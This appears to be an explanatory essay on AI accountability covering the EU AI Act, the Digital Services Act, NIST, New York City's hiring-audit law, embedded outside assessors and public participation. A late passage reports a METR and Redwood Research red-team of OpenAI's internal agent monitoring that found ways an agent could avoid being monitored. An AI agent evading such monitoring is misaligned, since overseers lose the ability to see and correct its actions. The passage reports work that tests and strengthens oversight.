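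In the third case, OpenAI hired a firm in Kenya to help train a filter that keeps toxic language out of chatbots. The firm's poorly paid workers read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence. Testing the finished model would not reveal the harm to these workers, because it happened before there was a model to test, and the more carefully they worked, the safer the model would look.

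These cases show that such harms occur, but not how common they are. The home-care case is also evidence against simply adding rules, because the law required the app.

### Where someone could step in

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University distinguishes a *harm*, which has happened to someone, from a *hazard*, which might lead to one. After Hurricane Katrina, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood-control system because the levees had failed, but weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. The essay recommends starting with the harm and working back to everyone who could help prevent it.

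Its main example is image-based sexual abuse, in which someone makes or shares intimate images of a person without consent. AI has made such images easy to fake. The essay describes several places to intervene:

| Place | Action | Who could take it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Remove images that victims have already reported | Dataset developers, using databases run by victims' organisations |
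| Model | Stress-test it and block abusive outputs | Model developers, with outside help in defining abuse |
| Payments and search | Stop paying sites that trade in the images, and delist copies | Payment companies and search engines |
| Hosting | Take images down when a victim reports them | Websites, as a US law of 2025 requires |

Cleaning a shared dataset protects everyone who might be harmed by any model trained on it, while abusers can get around a filter on one model by using another. The essay also argues that different tasks need different mixes of independence, representativeness, expertise and capacity to act. A developer usually has technical expertise and the capacity to act, but it can't be independent of itself.

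The same approach works for failures described earlier. The health-care program could have predicted illness instead of cost, and OpenAI's uneasy testers could have delayed the GPT-4o update. The Dutch tax office could have learned from affected families years sooner if someone had been responsible for comparing their complaints.

### The case for concentrating on models

Testing a model has practical advantages over process rules. Two laboratories can give the same prompts to the same model and compare the results, while two inspectors may disagree about whether a company has a good safety culture. A developer that fixes a fault before release protects every later user. Some outputs, such as a fake intimate image of a real person, are harmful in themselves, so it makes sense to prevent them at the source. The Knight essay reports these last two arguments and accepts that model evaluations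 are necessary but not sufficient.

A company can also follow process rules without changing its product, for example by holding a review meeting and filing the minutes. The essay uses the term "regulatory managerialism", from the legal scholars Julie Cohen and Ari Waldman, for the use of corporate management routines as a form of regulation. It applies this criticism to companies that test their own models, but process rules are at least as vulnerable. xAI promised stricter review of Grok's instructions in May 2025, but by July the chatbot was praising Hitler.

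The European Union has already amended its AI Act because of the burden on companies, which the amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes as heavier than expected. The Act had required every company that develops or uses AI to ensure that its staff understood the technology well enough. Companies must now support staff in learning about AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

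Developers reasonably object that they can't control what every customer does. A law can allow for this by holding each party responsible for what it can control. The same regulation bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A developer breaks the ban if it sells a system intended for this purpose, or one that can foreseeably be used for it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A business that uses an AI system breaks the ban only if it uses the system to make such images.

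Process rules are easier to defend when somebody can check their results. An employer could satisfy a rule to "review its hiring software for bias" by writing a memo. If the employer instead had to report whom its recruiters chose with and without the software's advice, an inspector could see whether the advice changed their choices.

### Feedback loops in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. The Act calls the companies that develop these systems *providers* and the organisations that use them *deployers*. The strictest duties would not normally apply to an assistant that only drafts emails, however much it changed its users' taste.

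Chen and Metcalf note that European Parliament committees wanted the Act's standards to cover risks to society and "sociotechnical aspects" of AI, but that negotiators rejected the proposal. Deman's student paper, *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), accordingly treats the Act as a product-safety law. Deman argues that the Act can reduce bias as a technical fault, but that it leaves unlawful discrimination to older laws and has a gap where bias emerges only in use.

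Three articles of the EU AI Act nevertheless deal with parts of the loop between AI and people. Article 15 covers feedback loops, Article 14 automation bias and Article 27 effects on fundamental rights. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit. Articles 14 and 15 will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules.

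Article 15, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires developers to limit the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". But this duty covers only systems that continue to learn after release, which leaves out several loops:

- A policing program with fixed weights could read new crime records every week, including records from patrols it had recommended. Its outputs would affect its inputs although it never learned anything.
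- People who worked with a biased network in the sad-faces experiment became more biased themselves, although nobody retrained the network.
- A lender might replace its model once a year with one trained on the latest defaults. The wording leaves unclear whether this counts as a system that continues to learn.

A broader sentence in Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people. A regulator could use it against some of these loops, but would first have to decide what resilience means for a police force, for example.

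The explanatory text of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes biases as "inclined to gradually increase" when a system's outputs affect its later inputs. In simulations of these feedback loops, however, bias has also levelled off or faded, so a regulator needs to measure the effect of each particular loop.

*Distribution shift*, a difference between the data a system receives in use and its training data, could provide a warning. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists feedback loops among its causes. But a lender that saw such a shift in its default rate couldn't tell from the shift alone whether its own interest charges or a recession had caused it.

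Article 15 also requires a system's accuracy to stay consistent throughout its life. Since successful treatment can make a hospital's predictions look wrong, an inspector who checked only accuracy might order the hospital to repair a system that was helping patients.

Developers will have to monitor high-risk systems after release, and the European Commission must publish guidance, including a voluntary template, by September 2027. The template could include outcomes with and without the system as well as accuracy. Under strict conditions, the amended Act also lets companies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, even in systems that aren't high-risk. It doesn't require them to do so for those systems.

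### Whether human oversight corrects bad outputs

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires developers to enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

Making people aware of automation bias is a weak remedy. In the experiments on tissue samples, warnings reduced the errors people picked up from a faulty AI but didn't eliminate them. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act puts too much of the duty to raise awareness on developers, when automation bias also depends on where and how people use a system. For example, a developer can write a clear warning, but the employer decides how much time a recruiter has to read résumés.

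Overseers can also add mistakes. Suppose software handles 1,000 benefit claims and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer catches 40 percent of the errors, which corrects 40 claims, but also wrongly overrules 5 percent of the 900 correct decisions, which spoils 45. The office ends up with 105 errors instead of 100. In general, oversight reduces the number of errors only if

share of errors caught × wrong outputs > share of correct outputs overruled × correct outputs

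If the software got 200 claims wrong, the same reviewer would correct 80 and spoil 40, a clear improvement. If it got only 20 wrong, the reviewer would correct 8 and would have to spoil no more than 8 of the other 980, or about 0.8 percent, to avoid increasing the total number of errors. Reviewers therefore have to be more selective about changing decisions as the software improves. Counting errors isn't always enough, because preventing one family's ruin may justify delaying several payments to others.

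The field trials suggest that people can sometimes be selective enough, since both the social workers and the Wisconsin judge probably made better decisions than their tools would have alone.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. Green also worries that a human reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable and can then take the blame for its mistakes. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complains that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea". Green would require government agencies to show that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. The child-protection trial suggests that some agencies could do this.

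An inspector could check in an afternoon for a named overseer, a training certificate and a stop button, but none of these shows that the overseer catches errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares such checklists with experiments on real overseers, which are more informative but expensive and specific to one workplace. As a compromise, a benefits office could slip a few claims with known errors into each reviewer's ordinary work. It would also need to include correct decisions that look suspicious, or reviewers could score well by overruling everything.

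For some biometric systems, such as face recognition, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each person would accept 60 percent of false matches and they judged independently, both would accept only 36 percent. But two people who trust the same software may miss the same errors, and then the second check adds little. The Act allows exceptions for police and border control, where a false match can lead to an arrest.

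### Impact assessments before use

*Article 27*, as published by the European Commission, comes closest to covering the whole setting in which people use a system. Before first using most listed high-risk systems, public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance must assess the effect on fundamental rights. They must describe the process the system will be part of, how long and how often they will use it, whom it may affect, the specific risks of harm, and the arrangements for human oversight. They must also plan what to do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain, and send the assessment's results to a regulator.

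A Dutch benefits office filling in this assessment would have to describe what happens to a family after the model flags it. That might expose the all-or-nothing repayment rule. But the assessment would be written by the same officials who regarded the rule as lawful and necessary, and Article 27 doesn't require them to ask any families.

It also leaves out most private employers. A company that screens job applicants with AI is using a high-risk system. The system's developer has duties, but the company needn't do this assessment unless it provides a public service. The omission is surprising, given how closely volunteers followed biased hiring recommendations.

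The amending regulation lets organisations reuse parts of an existing data protection assessment, and requires the EU's AI Office to provide a questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool. Reuse saves time where the two assessments overlap, but these changes also make it easier to complete the assessment without talking to the staff who will use the system. A regulator could guard against this by checking a random sample of assessments against complaints a year later.

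### Systemic risks on large platforms

Most social media feeds aren't high-risk systems under the AI Act, but the EU's Digital Services Act covers the largest ones. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and take steps to reduce the "systemic risks" from their design or use, including risks to elections, public debate, children and mental well-being. The Knight essay describes this as a sociotechnical approach because the assessment covers both a service's algorithms and how people use them.

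Each platform must also pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments or negative, and the platform must respond to any recommendations. It must publish the audit report and its own risk assessment but can remove confidential information. The law limits conflicts of interest by barring auditors from selling related services to the platform around the time of the audit, but the platform still chooses its auditor.

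An audit can establish that a platform assessed a risk and did what it promised, but this doesn't show how its feed affects users. An auditor reading X's documents, for example, would probably not discover the political effects that the feed experiment found. An auditor could learn more by asking for the platform's own experiments or requiring a new one in which some users keep the old feed.

Kieslich and colleagues, whom the Knight essay quotes, criticise risk assessments under both EU laws for relying too much on developers' perceptions and giving affected groups little say. They add that technical criteria can hide conflicts between values. A feed that reduces hostility might also reduce how often people hear about a genuine injustice, and measuring hostility cannot determine what trade-off between the two is acceptable.

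The Digital Services Act also lets approved researchers request platforms' internal data. This could make a company's claims easier to check, but data on what users saw and did won't always separate the feed's influence from users' own choices. Researchers would still need the platform's cooperation, or a tool like the browser extensions, to change what people see.

### A voluntary framework and a city law in the United States

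The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It groups the work of managing AI risks under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. An employer using a hiring system, for example, would decide who is responsible for it, describe its setting and the people it affects, measure the risks, and act on the results. The framework covers the people who use a system and the setting they work in, as well as the model.

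NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, so an employer can adopt all, some or none of it. Its treatment of social effects has also become a political issue. In July 2025, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. According to the Knight essay, NIST's later work has concentrated on technical questions, such as how to evaluate models for misuse. Federal agencies must follow stronger rules for their own use of AI, which the Biden administration issued and the Trump administration revised and reissued. These rules apply to particular uses of AI rather than to models in general.

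New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is narrower and compulsory. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor check them for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 50 percent of White applicants, the highest rate for any group, and 30 percent of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.6. Employers must publish the ratio, but the law doesn't set a minimum.

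In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such a tool, and the law lets employers decide for themselves whether theirs is covered. Outsiders can't tell an employer that doesn't need an audit from one that is hiding a bad result.

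The city's definition makes this worse because it generally covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule a human's conclusion. An employer can avoid an audit by saying recruiters weigh the score alongside other factors. But the hiring volunteers also made the final choice themselves and still largely followed a biased system.

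Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. A better law could require every employer above a certain size to declare whether it uses such a tool, so that regulators could tell whether an employer without an audit needed one. It could also require the impact ratio of the final hiring decisions, which would show how recruiters used the tool's advice.

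### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies can leave problems out of their public reports, so some evaluators have sought access to the companies themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

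OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

In an earlier investigation with such access, researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring. It also reports that, when the testing began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the part of training in which models learn from rewards. Questioning a finished chatbot could not have revealed this gap. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for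 its most capable models.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Unlike bank examiners, who are public officials with legal powers, METR's staff depend on agreements with the companies they assess. The Knight essay cites a proposal by Stein and colleagues for public bodies to take part directly in audits of advanced AI, which might require hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the United States. Until governments hire those staff, voluntary access is much better than no access.

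The right to redact is reasonable for trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but it becomes a problem if readers can't tell how much is missing. Assessors could publish the number of redactions, the general reason for each, and whether any changed a conclusion. Publication delays matter most around a launch, because a warning that appears two months later can't protect the first users.

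The assessors are mainly experts in how models behave and how companies control them. An assessor with access to OpenAI's launch records might have noticed the testers' unease about the GPT-4o update. Finding out whether the update damaged anyone's friendships would take different work, such as a follow-up survey of users.

### Public participation in choosing data and objectives

Assessors can check whether a company meets its own goals, but the company still chooses those goals. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the public a say through *social choice theory*, the mathematical study of how groups turn conflicting preferences into a decision. The paper identifies choices at almost every stage, including whether to build a system, what data it learns from, what it is rewarded for in training, and how good it must be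 before release.

The email company's choice of reference data determined how warm its assistant's drafts would be. Suppose five people decide what share of that data should be warm. Two frequent users want 70 and 60 percent, a job applicant wants 40, and two people who receive the emails want 30 and 20. The average is 44 percent and the median, the middle answer, is 40. If both frequent users exaggerate and ask for 100 percent, the average rises to 58 but the median stays at 40. Bachmann and colleagues recommend median-based methods for setting numerical thresholds for this reason.

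Choosing principles for a chatbot needs a different method. Suppose 60 people approve of principles A and B, 40 approve of C and D, and there is room for two. Picking the two most popular principles gives A and B, so the other 40 people get nothing they approve of. A proportional method scores each possible pair by counting 1 for the first principle in it that a person approves of and ½ for the second, then picks a pair with the highest total. A and B score 60 × 1.5 = 90, while a mixed pair such as A and C scores 60 + 40 = 100, so each side gets one principle. This is fairer in one sense, but the two principles might conflict, and somebody would have to decide which takes priority.

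Developers can also test whether a finished system responds to what people asked for. One test that Bachmann and colleagues propose is *participation*, which requires that nobody get a worse result by stating their preferences than by staying silent. A tester could run the same request with and without one group's stated preferences and count how often including them left the group worse off.

Anthropic has tried a simpler form of public input. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and trained a model on the resulting principles. This model showed less bias across nine social categories than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. This is evidence that public input can change a model without making it less capable. Bachmann and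 colleagues point out that the process offered no formal guarantees about how it combined people's views.

The choice of participants can matter more than the voting method. If the email company leaves out the two people who receive the emails, the median rises from 40 to 60 percent, even though nobody has changed their mind or exaggerated. Bachmann and colleagues want "stakeholders" to include everyone affected, but leave open how to identify them and how much weight each group should have. They suggest that a deliberative council advised by experts could decide the weights, though somebody would still have to choose the council.

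Drawing names at random can miss the people with most at stake, even though it seems neutral. If one person in 500 belongs to a group that a benefits system treats badly, a random assembly of 150 has about a 74 percent chance of including none of them. Reserving seats would help if the organisers already knew which groups were at risk. In the Dutch case, they might not have known until a lawyer noticed the pattern.

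Repeating the vote later wouldn't necessarily correct a bad choice. If real users' tastes followed the reference data, as tastes did in the model of warm and plain drafts, a panel that chose 40 percent warm drafts might be happy with 40 percent a year later because its members had got used to them. The company could also ask some people who had never used the assistant and compare their answers with the panel's.

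Bachmann and colleagues don't count the developer as one of the stakeholders, because it ultimately decides how the system works. A developer can therefore run a careful vote and then ignore the result, unless a law or contract obliges it to follow the vote or explain why it didn't.
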